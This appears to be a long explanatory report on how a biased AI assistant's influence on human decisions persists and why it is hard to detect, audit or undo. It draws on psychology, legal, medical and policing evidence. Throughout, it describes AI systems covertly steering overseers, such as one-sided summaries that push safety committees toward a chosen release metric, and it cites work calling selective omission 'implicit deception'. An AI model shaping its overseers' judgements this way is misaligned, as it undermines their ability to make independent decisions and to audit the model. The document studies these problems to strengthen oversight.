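Psychologists have tested whether a group keeps a norm after the people who introduced it have left. Jacobs and Campbell ran the classic experiment in 1961, using an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. Because there is no real movement to measure, people rely heavily on each other's estimates. MacNeil and Sherif's *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* describes the procedure. Left to themselves, people estimated that the light moved about 4 inches. Jacobs and Campbell planted confederates who reported 15 to 16 inches, then replaced the group's members one at a time with newcomers, so that eventually no confederates remained.

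The newcomers went along with the exaggerated estimates at first and passed them on to later newcomers. The exaggeration lasted for several generations after the last confederate left, but decayed as the groups drifted back towards the natural estimate. Jacobs and Campbell thought this was partly because each newcomer gave estimates slightly closer to what they saw than their predecessors had. Adding more confederates at the start made little clear difference.

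MacNeil and Sherif repeated the experiment in the 1970s with less extreme norms. In their larger room, groups without confederates settled on typical estimates of 4 to 6 inches. In the other groups of four, three confederates gave estimates centred on either 12 or 18 inches, and the researchers replaced one member after every round of 30 judgements. The table shows how many of the group's judgements were still within the confederates' range.

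| Generation without any confederates | Norm of about 12 inches | Norm of about 18 inches |
|---|---|---|
| First | 91% | 63% |
| Second | 83% | 28% |
| Fourth | 72% | 5% |
| Sixth | 37% | 1% |
| Eighth | 27% | 2% |

Norms that differed more from what people would have chosen anyway collapsed sooner. The exact percentages are uncertain, because there were only two groups for each norm and all the participants were teenage boys. But the gap between the two columns is large, and another experiment supports the same conclusion.

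In that experiment, which Weick and Gilfillan published in 1971, groups of three played a game without talking. Each member named a number, and the three numbers had to add up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work, and the experimenters assigned each group either an easy or a difficult one. The groups dropped the difficult procedures by the fourth generation but kept the easy ones through all eleven, although other procedures would have been just as easy.

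The easy procedures are the closest match to an AI system's lean. A rule that is about as good as the alternatives can last indefinitely, because it doesn't cause the extra trouble that gives people a reason to change a plainly worse one. The experimenters taught the assigned procedure to every newcomer, which probably helped it survive, but companies also train their new staff. The result may not carry over fully to the release rule, since a metric that hides dangerous weak spots may eventually cause visible harm.

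Norms outside the laboratory vary just as much in how long they last. MacNeil and Sherif mention an old custom in the US Army of addressing officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"). It had almost vanished a year into the Second World War, after a great influx of civilians into the ranks. English spelling, by contrast, owes much of its awkwardness to Norman-French scribes and has outlasted many attempts at reform. One difference may be that soldiers taught the custom by example, whereas dictionaries and schools maintain spelling.

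In *Institutional Theories of Organization* (1987), the sociologist Lynne Zucker offers an explanation for why formal organisations preserve norms so well, building on her 1977 laboratory experiment. She argues that practices take hold more readily when they belong to formal roles and continuing routines than when they belong to informal relationships. Newcomers pick up these formal practices easily, keep them for a long time without asking for further justification, and resist changing them. A formal role separates a practice from the person who started it, so a new reviewer who learns "this is how release reviewers do it" isn't being given one colleague's opinion to disagree with.

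An organisation can keep a practice after its reasons for the practice change. Zucker cites the reform of city governments in the United States, where supporters first defended civil service rules as a way to get rid of corruption and party bosses. Later they treated the same rules as something that every modern government has. If this happens to a release rule, nobody will remember the assistant's argument for it, and refuting that argument will not weaken the rule.

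Practices also become hard to change when other organisations depend on them. In another of Zucker's examples, a college that wants to replace grades with written comments needs graduate schools to accept the comments. A laboratory that has reported average failure rates to regulators and customers for three years would face a similar obstacle. Zucker acknowledges that researchers have mostly tested this theory piecemeal and seldom tested its causal predictions. She also notes that stable routines save effort, so an organisation that questioned every rule would waste much of its time.

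### Why agreement between teams can mislead

Someone who doubts a rule may look at what other teams do. If four teams chose the same metric after consulting the same model, their agreement may be closer to one judgement in its favour than the four separate judgements it appears to be.

If four teams each tossed a coin to choose between two equally good metrics, all four would agree one time in eight. If they instead consulted a model that favours one metric, and their choices matched its lean 86% of the time, as in the trial with professional analysts, all four would agree about 55% of the time (0.86⁴). Agreement would be more than four times as common, even though nobody had learned anything about which metric is better.

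Statisticians have a standard formula for how many independent judgements a set of correlated ones is worth:

Effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of teams and *ρ* is the correlation between any two teams' choices. In the analysts' trial, the lean settled about 72% of choices. Two teams' choices are linked only when the lean settles both, so *ρ* is about 0.72 × 0.72, or 0.52. Four teams then count as about 1.6 independent ones. A hundred teams count as fewer than two, because asking more people who use the same model mostly produces the model's recommendation again.

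The calculation assumes that the lean has nothing to do with merit. If the model favours a metric because it is better, the agreement is a good thing, but it is still largely one judgement and deserves only that much confidence. The same problem can arise without AI, for example when four teams hire the same consultant, but those teams would probably know that they had. Readers of a memo that doesn't mention the assistant have no reason to suspect a common source. Using models from different companies would help only to the extent that their leans differ.

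### The football match that never took place

In October 2025, West Midlands Police made a case for banning supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club, from a game in Birmingham. Their evidence included a football match that Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, had invented. This was an error rather than a bias, and Copilot had not been shut down, but the case is useful here because official inquiries have traced how an AI system's output passed from one document to another and lost its source.

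The police sent their recommendation to Birmingham City Council's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on safety at sports grounds. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee, gives the timeline. Officers briefed the group on 7 October, and two days later its chair asked them for a clearer rationale. A police commander replied on 10 October with a letter about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam. Some of the letter's questionable claims came from an AI search. On 16 October the group decided that no away supporters should attend.

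The invented match appeared only after that decision. Amid public criticism, the group arranged to reconsider the matter on 24 October, and its chair asked the police for a written report. The report stated that Maccabi's last match in the UK was against West Ham United in November 2023, but no such match took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) lists this among eight inaccuracies in the report. An interviewee in the force told Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, that the match came from a Copilot search and was a "hallucination", meaning a false statement that a model presents as fact.

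The invented match therefore cannot have caused the original ban. The AI-derived claims in the letter might have contributed, because the letter came six days before the decision. But Cooke found that the police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, although the commanders would have had them in mind. Cooke's main explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Officers had come to see the Maccabi supporters as unusually dangerous, and they overstated the evidence of that danger.

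People made some of the errors without any known help from AI. The written report gave the number of Dutch officers on duty in Amsterdam as 5,000, but the Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors it was 1,200. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called the 5,000 a "professional assumption". Nobody can say whether the ban would have gone ahead without Copilot, but the ban had plenty of other support.

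The group's requests for more evidence made the police's case longer and less accurate. The first led to the letter, and the second to the report with the invented match. The police seem to have responded by collecting more material in favour of the ban rather than testing what they already had. The Home Affairs Committee criticised the group for not challenging the police enough. Asking only for a stronger argument may produce just that, and the group might have learned more by asking for the best evidence against a ban.

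The force had a unit for checking intelligence, but Cooke found that some of the report's contents had never passed through it. Senior officers approved the report, the force used it in its messages to the media, and officers repeated some of its claims to MPs. By then several steps separated the claims from the AI search, and the people defending them did not know about the search.

Between them, journalists, MPs and inspectors uncovered the errors. In late November, *The Sunday Times* reported that the Dutch police disputed parts of the report. On 1 December, MPs asked Guildford about the West Ham match. He blamed "social media scraping" and denied that the match came from an AI search. The Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police accused of using AI in report justifying Maccabi ban* quotes him as calling the match one element in a document of eight or nine pages whose key points he stood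 by. On 6 January, he told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search.

Guildford corrected this on 12 January, after he learned about the use of Copilot through the force's work on its response to Cooke's inspection. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that he had not deliberately misled MPs, because nobody had told him, although others in the force already knew. It also criticised his lack of curiosity, since MPs had asked him directly about AI five weeks earlier. This suggests that a sincere denial from the head of an organisation is weak evidence that AI played no part in a decision.

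The correction came too late to change the decision, as Aston Villa had played Maccabi without away supporters on 6 November, more than two months before Guildford's letter. Guildford has since retired. Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026) reported in March that the force's use of Copilot was still temporarily suspended. GB News' *Police STILL working with AI tool used to support Maccabi fan ban* reported that more than 20 other forces were still using it.

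In August 2026 the police watchdog for England and Wales, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a member of staff. The staff member is alleged to have taken inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC has not yet decided whether any of the five has a case to answer.

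## Can the influence be undone once it is discovered?

People can usually weaken an AI system's influence once they discover it, but telling those affected to ignore it rarely removes it completely. In experiments with biased writing assistants, neither a warning beforehand nor a debriefing afterwards reduced the shift in people's attitudes. Judges and jurors also keep using evidence they know they should disregard. If new people make the decision, or a rule is set to expire, nobody has to forget what they have learned. Both approaches take time, though, and can discard good advice along with the bad.

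### Restoring code and restoring a belief

A programmer can undo a change to code because version-control software keeps a copy of every earlier state. If an AI agent adds a function on Tuesday and someone finds a fault in it on Friday, the programmer can compare Friday's code with Monday's, see which lines the agent added, and remove them. An administrator who revokes an access key doesn't need an earlier copy, because the computer checks the key at every login and will now refuse it. Deleting an entry from an assistant's stored memory is also simple, since the assistant can no longer read it when it answers.

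These fixes can be incomplete. Other code may use the faulty function, revoking a key doesn't bring back data that someone copied with it, and a deleted memory may survive in a backup. But people know what state the system should be in and can test whether it has reached it.

Even an overseer who sincerely tries to return to an earlier view may misremember what it was. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman had high-school students discuss school busing with a persuasive participant who was secretly working with the researchers. The students changed their minds, then remembered their original opinions as closer to their new ones than they had been. Writing down one's view before consulting the system would help, but few people do.

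By the time anyone discovers the influence, people have usually based other beliefs on the one it produced. The engineer who lost faith in a benchmark still preferred the training method it had favoured, and may already have recommended that method to colleagues. Nothing alerts the engineer that this preference depended on the benchmark, whereas a program usually stops with an error message when a programmer deletes a function that other code needs.

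### Warnings about a biased writing assistant

Researchers have tested whether warnings protect people from the influence of an AI writing assistant. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*). Some used an assistant that favoured one side, which affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

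Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues then ran two experiments with 2,582 people and published them in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes how they worked. In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the model's arguments, then wrote without its help.

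People who wrote with the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the information alone does not explain the shift. About 30% of the people with the assistant never accepted a suggestion, and their attitudes shifted too.

The other experiment tested the remedies. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people and, weeks later, had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the suggestions came from GPT-4. The researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias beforehand and debriefed others straight afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift in participants' opinions. The control group's opinions did not move.

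The wording of a warning could matter a great deal. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the researchers tested a disclaimer similar to "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." A reader who follows that advice will look for false statements. But one of the assistant's suggestions was that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Checking that claim would not reveal a simple mistake, because it is a contested legal opinion. A warning that said which side the assistant favored and gave the missing arguments might work better.

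Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not show why writing with the assistant changed attitudes. People may have adjusted their opinions to match their essays, inferred their opinions from what they had written, or had the assistant's arguments fresh in their minds. In each case, a debriefing about the assistant comes too late, because the participant has already written the essay. But the experiments measured only short-term effects, so a debriefing might still make the shift fade sooner.

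A warning may have helped participants in Vicente and Matute's tissue-sample experiments, but they could check the system's label against the image in front of them. An overseer choosing between two defensible metrics has no comparable way to check the choice.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Psychologists knew decades before language models that a belief can survive the loss of all the evidence for it. In *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), Anderson, Lepper and Ross gave Stanford students descriptions of two firefighters, one successful and one not. Half the students read that the successful firefighter preferred risky choices, and the rest read that he preferred cautious ones. The researchers then told some students that they had invented both firefighters and did not know whether risk-takers really did better.

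In their second experiment, they also had some students write an explanation of the pattern before learning that the cases were fictitious. All the students then estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option in new situations. The table shows the average estimate for good firefighters minus the average for bad ones, in percentage points.

| What the students did | Cases that favoured risk | Cases that favoured caution | Gap between the two |
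|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned that the cases were invented | +42 | −39 | 81 |
| Wrote an explanation, then learned the truth | +37 | −31 | 68 |
| Learned the truth without writing an explanation | +26 | −10 | 36 |

If the truth had fully undone the effect, the gap would have been about zero. It was still 36 points among students who had explained nothing and 68 points among those who had given an explanation. Each cell had only ten students, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain, but the effect of explaining was statistically significant.

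The students understood that the cases were invented but thought this was irrelevant, because the pattern seemed true anyway. One warned the researchers that the experiment would fail, since "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative". Students in the other group were just as convinced that it was negative.

Anderson and colleagues suggest that an explanation becomes independent of the evidence that prompted it. A student who has reasoned that firefighters must take risks to save lives still has that reason after the two cases are discredited. An overseer who has written a memo in favour of a metric is in a similar position. In Anthropic's trial, most of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments in their own explanations. Keeping the belief can be rational, since even an invented case can draw attention to a real mechanism. But the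 two groups of students held opposite beliefs about firefighters, so they could not both be right.

A debriefing can undo a false impression if it also explains why such impressions persist. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, 1975) gave students random scores on a test of whether they could tell real suicide notes from fake ones. After an ordinary debriefing, in which they were told the scores were random, students with high scores still rated their ability higher than students with low scores did. When the debriefing also explained how people hold on to such impressions, the false self-perceptions generally disappeared. An impression left by a biased summary may be harder to undo, because the summary also gives arguments for it.

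Corrections of plain factual errors also work fairly well. In a 2020 meta-analysis of 32 studies with 6,527 participants, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky found that corrections did not completely remove the effect of misinformation, which psychologists call its continued influence. The remaining effect was a correlation of only about 0.05, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. Corrections were less successful when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had heard it repeatedly, or when the correction came late. All three conditions are likely when an overseer has used a trusted assistant for months.

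### Evidence that judges and jurors should ignore

Courts often have to undo the influence of information that someone has already heard. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) tested whether judges could do this. The judges read short cases, and only some versions contained information that the law required them to disregard.

| Information to disregard | Decision | Judges who did not see it | Judges who saw it |
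|---|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff's admission to a lawyer that he never asked for the film credit he was suing over | Found for the plaintiff | 56% | 29% |
| An alleged victim's sexual history | Convicted the defendant | 49% | 20% |
| A $10 million demand in settlement talks | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| What the police found in a search | Found that the police had good enough grounds for it | 24% | 28% |

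For the admission and the sexual history, the right-hand column includes only judges who had themselves ruled the information inadmissible. The information still affected their verdicts, even though they had just applied the rule against it. The few judges who admitted the information convicted or found for the plaintiff at rates not reliably different from those of the judges who excluded it.

Judges did much better with the police search. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may have rules of thumb for such cases, such as refusing a search that rests only on an officer's claim to have smelled drugs. A judge who applies a fixed test has less need to consider what the police found. The study would probably have missed an effect of ten percentage points, so knowing what the police found may still have influenced the judges somewhat. Still, the result suggests that overseers should write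 down their criteria before they read a system's recommendation.

Jurors have similar difficulty. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay et al., 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that telling jurors to ignore evidence does not effectively eliminate its impact. It also found that giving jurors a reason may help, although *Inducing Jurors to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Pickel, 1995) had concluded that a legal explanation does not.

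Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, compared several instructions in a set of experiments with 1,432 Americans. The participants heard an ambiguous theft case, and some also heard about an illegal recording in which the defendant admitted taking the money. The researchers report odds, which convert to these percentages:

| What participants heard | Share who found the defendant guilty |
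|---|---|
| No recording | 56% |
| The recording, with no instruction to ignore it | 94% |
| The recording and a simple instruction to ignore it | 82% |
| The recording and an explanation that it violated the defendant's rights | 83% |
| The recording and a request to make an effort, because ignoring it is hard | 75% |
| The recording and a 50-cent bonus for matching the majority of people who had not heard it | 75% |

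The instructions removed about a third to a half of the effect. People offered a bonus had to estimate what they would have decided without the recording, and they were still too likely to convict. An overseer has to make the same kind of estimate to undo an AI system's influence.

Not all improper evidence needs correcting. In the same experiments, hearing that the defendant had a criminal record did not measurably raise convictions, although the researchers had expected it to and tried several versions. Asking people to neutralise information that had not biased them may even have made them too lenient, though that result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

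Stronger treatment may work better. In *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024) made mock jurors suspicious of the evidence, gave them a substantive reason to disregard it, asked them to commit to doing so, and had them advise future jurors. Sandberg and colleagues report that this combination significantly lowered conviction rates compared with the other groups. One of those groups had never heard the evidence, so the treatment may have overcorrected, making jurors less likely to convict than if they had never heard it. Correcting the influence means restoring the original chance of conviction, which is harder than lowering it.

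### Retracted trials in medicine

In medicine, institutions sometimes withdraw a bad input after others have built on it. By the time a journal retracts a clinical trial, publicly withdrawing the paper, researchers may have included the trial in a systematic review, which pools the results of many trials, and doctors' associations may have used that review to write treatment guidelines.

The VITALITY study, published in the BMJ as *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), followed 1,330 retracted trials through this chain. It found that 847 reviews had included retracted trials in a total of 4,095 pooled analyses. The researchers exactly reproduced 3,902 of these analyses and reran each without the retracted trials.

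| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect, for example from benefit to harm | 8.4% |
| Whether the result was statistically significant | 16.0% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

In about four-fifths of the analyses, the result kept the same direction and significance. But 68 reviews contained analyses whose conclusions changed substantially, and the researchers found 157 guideline documents that had used evidence from those reviews. Not all of these guidelines gave bad advice as a result. In one review, 19 trials together favoured one anti-sickness drug over another, but the three that remained after the retractions showed no clear difference. A 2014 guideline cited the review but did not use that comparison.

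Retraction did little to correct the reviews. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of them issued a correction. About 38% of the reviews were published after at least one of the trials they included had been retracted, so their authors could have known about the retraction.

This was a comparatively easy case. Reviews list the trials they use and calculate pooled results with a formula, so anyone with the data can remove one trial and recalculate the result. Even so, Xu and colleagues had to search more than 82,000 citations and train 60 student volunteers to extract the data. People seldom list the AI answers behind their beliefs, so the decisions that a system affected are much harder to find. Once someone finds such a decision, there is no formula for working out what a committee would have concluded without the system.

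### Replacing the explanation

A correction works better when it replaces the explanation it removes. In a 1994 study by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report blamed paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the paint to explain details such as the thick smoke, because they had no other explanation. Readers relied on it less when the correction also mentioned evidence of arson.

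This remedy needs a true explanation, which may take a proper investigation to find. It works best for factual errors. If an AI system wrongly reports that a software fault caused a model to fail, engineers can find the real cause and tell everyone who read the report.

A lean is harder to replace, because the system may have said nothing false. If a committee learns that its assistant favoured the average failure rate, the members will understand why the summaries opened with that number, but they still won't know which metric to use. They also need to hear the strongest argument for using the worst-category rate. Anderson and colleagues similarly proposed that their students could try to explain the opposite pattern after learning that the cases were invented. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that asking people to consider the opposite corrected their judgements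 more than asking them to be fair and unbiased.

Preparing the opposite case takes far less work than holding a new inquiry. But someone has to write it, and a committee that asks another AI model to do so may get a weak case or one that introduces a new bias. This approach also leaves the decision with the same people, who may hear the case and still vote as before.

### Giving the decision to other people

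One option is to give the decision to people who never saw the system's output, because they do not have to forget it. Engel and colleagues say the most conservative response to inadmissible evidence is to declare a mistrial and start again with a new judge and jury. Wistrich and colleagues likewise recommend that judges step aside more readily, even when they do not feel biased. Some judges in their study had the same idea, including one who added a "recuse self" box to the questionnaire and ticked it.

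A laboratory could do this by asking a new committee to choose its release metric. The new members would need the original test results, because A's old summaries would lead them to emphasize the average too. They would also have to avoid using A's successor if its developers had trained it on those summaries. The first committee could answer factual questions but should not make a recommendation. By contrast, when Birmingham's safety group reconsidered its ban on Maccabi supporters, it asked the same police force for another report.

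The main difficulty is finding enough qualified people who did not use the system. If 36 of a laboratory's 40 safety reviewers used it, the laboratory cannot fill a committee of five from the other four. It could bring in outsiders, but they would need access to confidential results and time to learn the subject. They might also make mistakes that the original reviewers would have avoided.

Withdrawal can succeed even if a fresh committee chooses the same metric again. It only has to bring the chance of choosing the average back to 50%, the same as for a committee given neutral summaries.

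A new committee corrects only the decision it makes. The old members keep their beliefs and may apply them to the next question, so replacing them makes most sense for a rule or metric that will govern many later decisions. For a minor choice that is easy to reverse, the effort of replacing them would probably outweigh the harm from the bias.

### Rules that expire

A fixed expiry date forces an organisation to reconsider a rule even if nobody has found a problem with it. This helps against an unnoticed bias, because every other remedy depends on someone suspecting one. The rule also needs a vote to renew it and a plan for what happens if the vote fails. Without that plan, a laboratory whose release rule expired might have no safety limit.

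In the earlier calculation about a committee of five, the AI system's persuasion still made the rule about 9 percentage points more likely to be in force after three years if the rule had no expiry date. If the rule expires after two years and the committee votes on it again, the persuasion matters only through the remaining shift in the members' views, which accounted for only 3 points after ten months.

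The benefit depends on the committee taking the second vote seriously. If it renews nine rules out of ten without discussion, the advantage after three years is still about 8 points, almost the same as with no expiry date. The US Patriot Act suggests that this is a real risk. Congress gave 16 of the act's surveillance provisions an expiry date in 2001 and made 14 of them permanent in 2006. But an expiry date can sometimes end a rule. One of the other two provisions, which allowed the government to collect business records, lapsed in 2020 after several renewals.

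To keep the vote from being a formality, the committee could require supporters to argue for the rule again from current evidence, and include members who were not there the first time. The committee should also see the options the original draft left out. If an AI assistant with the same leaning writes the renewal memo, it may sway the committee in the same direction again.

Reviewing every rule would take a lot of staff time. An organisation with 200 rules that each last two years would have to review about 100 a year. If each review took five people two hours, the reviews would take 1,000 hours a year, or roughly half of one person's working year. Instability may be a bigger problem, since staff and customers cannot plan around rules that might disappear. It would make sense to set expiry dates only for rules that settle a judgement call, such as the choice of a metric or threshold, and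 not for routine procedures.

### Keeping the sound advice

Throwing out everything a biased system recommended can cause a larger distortion than the one it removes. Suppose the laboratory discovers A's lean and bans the average as a release metric. The chance of choosing the average falls to zero, when it would have been 50% with neutral summaries. In the formula for retained influence, A's effect goes from +0.2 to −0.5, so A would still affect the decision, but in the opposite direction and by more than twice as much.

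Redoing all the work by hand would also discard correct work, and it could introduce new errors. In Anthropic's trial, the agent's bias affected four choices, but the code and calculations around them were mostly sound, and people made far fewer serious errors with the biased agent than without AI.

The laboratory could therefore keep the failure counts in A's summaries, after checking them against the test logs, and reopen only the choice of metric. This requires separating what the system reported from what it recommended, which is fairly easy with a table of numbers but much harder when the recommendation affected which tests the laboratory ran.

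## Why is influence through people hard to audit?

Influence through people is hard to audit because nobody can observe what overseers would have decided without the AI system. An audit is an attempt to establish afterwards which decisions a system affected, and how. Without an audit, an organisation that wants to correct a biased system's influence has to guess which decisions to reopen, or reopen all of them. The obvious evidence is the system's transcripts and the overseers' own explanations, but both can seem sound even when the system's preference determined the decision.

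### The decision nobody saw

Suppose an auditor somehow knows the exact figures for System A, whose summaries raised a committee's chance of choosing the average failure rate from 50% to 70%. The committee did choose the average, and the auditor wants to know whether A was responsible. Out of 100 such committees, 70 would choose the average, and 50 would have done so with neutral summaries. If A's summaries never pushed anyone the other way, the chance that A changed this committee's choice is

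(0.7 − 0.5) / 0.7 ≈ 0.29

Even an auditor who knows exactly what effect the system has in general can say only that it probably did not change this particular decision, because nobody can run the committee again with members who never read the summaries.

Auditors can look for a stand-in for what the committee would have decided without the system's influence, such as its decision the year before. But the committee may have gained new members since then, or a bad incident may have made everyone more cautious. Other committees also differ in ways that could explain a different choice. An audit can therefore establish more about a large class of similar decisions than about any one of them. That is enough to show that a system has been biasing its users' choices, but not to settle whether a director should reverse last month's release.

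### Transcripts with nothing wrong in them

An accuracy check on A's 26 weekly summaries would find no errors. An auditor would see the lean only by comparing the summaries and noticing that every one opens with the average. In Anthropic's trial with professional analysts, the researchers knew which option each agent favoured because they had assigned it. An outside auditor who didn't know the assignments would have seen 50 conversations full of reasonable arguments for reasonable methods.

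*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) classifies the selective omission of contrary evidence as "implicit deception". Such omissions are hard to find because the auditor needs to know which options and arguments a fair summary would have included, and has to get that list from somewhere other than the transcript.

Collecting more transcripts helps to show that a model leans one way, but not how the lean affects people. A large developer has plenty of conversations to study, and Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. But the developer usually doesn't know what its users decided the following week, or what they would have decided without the model. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen of AISI points out that testing a model can show that its answers contain persuasive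 arguments. Whether the arguments work depends on who reads them, what that person already thought, and how long they have been using the system. The people who make the decision may never have used the system, like members of a release committee who vote based on an engineer's one-page memo.

### What people say about their reasons

Auditors can ask overseers whether the system influenced them, but the answers are unreliable. The classic evidence is a 1987 study in which Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents and students tour a house and estimate its value. They gave everyone the same information except for the listing price, which they varied.

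Psychologists measure the pull of such a number with an anchoring index:

Anchoring index = difference between the average estimates / difference between the listing prices

An index of 0% means the listing price had no effect, and 100% means estimates moved by the same amount as the price. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Daniel Kahneman reports an index of 41% for the agents and 48% for the students. So a listing price $10,000 higher raised the agents' estimates by about $4,100.

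The agents mostly denied this. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, writes that they said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement, whereas the students admitted that the price had influenced them. This probably overstates the difference between the groups. According to a column on interest.co.nz, a New Zealand financial news site, 81% of the agents wrongly said the listing price had no effect on them, but so did 63% of the students.

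A later study, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an anchoring index of 67% for agents and 86% for students. Expertise may therefore offer a little protection, but far less than the agents believed. Using the listing price can be reasonable, since sellers usually set it with some knowledge of the market. But an auditor who relied on interviews would have concluded that the price had almost no influence.

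The analysts in Anthropic's trial did much the same when they repeated the agent's arguments without mentioning the agent. Requarth suggests that experts might miss this kind of influence because noticing it takes a different skill from catching errors. A neuroscientist can tell when an AI system's comment on a grant proposal gets the science wrong, but may not notice that the comments have changed which problems seem worth thinking about. Even someone who rejects every suggestion can come away with a different set of questions.

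Interviewing people who understand AI well may not help either. Requarth cites a study in which participants used ChatGPT on questions from the US law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident about their performance but less accurate in judging it. The study measured how well people judged their scores, so it is only indirect evidence about whether they can detect influence. Interviews still have some use, because the analysts in the Anthropic trial remembered most of what they had chosen. An auditor can ask overseers what they decided and when, and use other evidence to work out why.

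### Auditors who use the same system

An auditor with thousands of pages of transcripts will probably want an AI system to read them. If it is the system under audit, or one with the same leanings, it may treat a one-sided summary as normal. IT之家 reports that the researchers behind the Anthropic trial warned that AI safety reviews could become less independent when many teams use the same model, with the same default preferences.

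In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, clearer prompts may have reduced the effect of framing on the agents' conclusions, but they did not eliminate it. An AI auditor with a detailed checklist could therefore still bring its own bias to an audit.

Human auditors can have the same problem if they used the system in their previous job or trained on guidance it helped write. They can partly protect themselves by fixing the list of options and the counting method before they open the transcripts. If the rule is "record which metric the summary mentions first", for example, the auditor's opinion of that metric, or a bias in the auditor's software, matters much less.

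### Judgement that moves by itself

An auditor who compares an overseer's judgement before and after six months with an AI system will usually find some change, because people are not consistent. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) measured how much 63 Duke University researchers changed their ratings of research ideas. Each researcher scored seven ideas in their own field from 0 to 10 in each of two rounds, a median of 23 days apart. An AI system generated six of the ideas. The seventh came from a recent paper and was identical in both rounds, though the researchers did not know they would see it again.

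The average score for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.12 to 1.01, so the average may not have moved at all. Individuals moved much more. The reliability of the scores was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score twice. Zhang and colleagues put the typical error in a single score at 1.585 points. Comparing two scores involves two such errors, so the smallest change in one person that is unlikely to be noise is

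1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

A researcher who gave the same idea a 4 in the first round and an 8 in the second might be inconsistent. If an overseer's rating of a safety test changed that much after months with an AI system, nobody could conclude from the two ratings alone that the system caused the change.

Zhang and colleagues cannot rule out that reading AI-generated ideas in the first round changed the researchers' standard for the human-written one. But nobody was arguing for or against the repeated idea, so the result is a reasonable estimate of how much ratings change when no one is trying to influence them.

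Averages are far more stable because individual inconsistencies tend to cancel out. Based on the published figures, a group of 63 would have about an 80% chance of revealing an average shift of 0.8 points. Repeating an unchanged item is also a good way to separate a change in the evaluators from a change in what they evaluate. Between rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned their AI system to the researchers' first scores and used it to pick new ideas. The system's apparent improvement disappeared once the team accounted for the change in how people scored the repeated idea.

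### How many decisions an audit needs

The smaller the influence, the more decisions an auditor has to compare. Suppose one group of overseers decides after reading outputs with a lean, another decides after reading neutral outputs, and about half of them would choose each option anyway. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size *d* at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

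*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / *d*² ≈ 3.92 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 0.5 × 0.5 measures how much a choice between two equally popular options varies by chance. Because *d* is squared, halving the shift quadruples the number of decisions needed.

| Shift in choices | Where a shift of this size might occur | Decisions needed in each group |
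|---|---|---|
| 72 points | Between opposite leans in Anthropic's trial | 8 |
| 36 points | Between one of those leans and neutral outputs, if both leans are equally strong | about 30 |
| 20 points | Between System A's summaries and neutral ones | about 100 |
| 5 points | The 36-point shift after most of it has faded | about 1,570 |

The last row assumes that 14% of the shift remains, as in the ten-month follow-up of political persuasion (0.14 × 36 ≈ 5). Nobody knows whether shifts in experts' choices of method fade at that rate. If they do, an audit of the same influence ten months after shutdown would need about fifty times as many decisions as one done while the system was in use. The best time to look for a lean's effect is therefore before shutdown.

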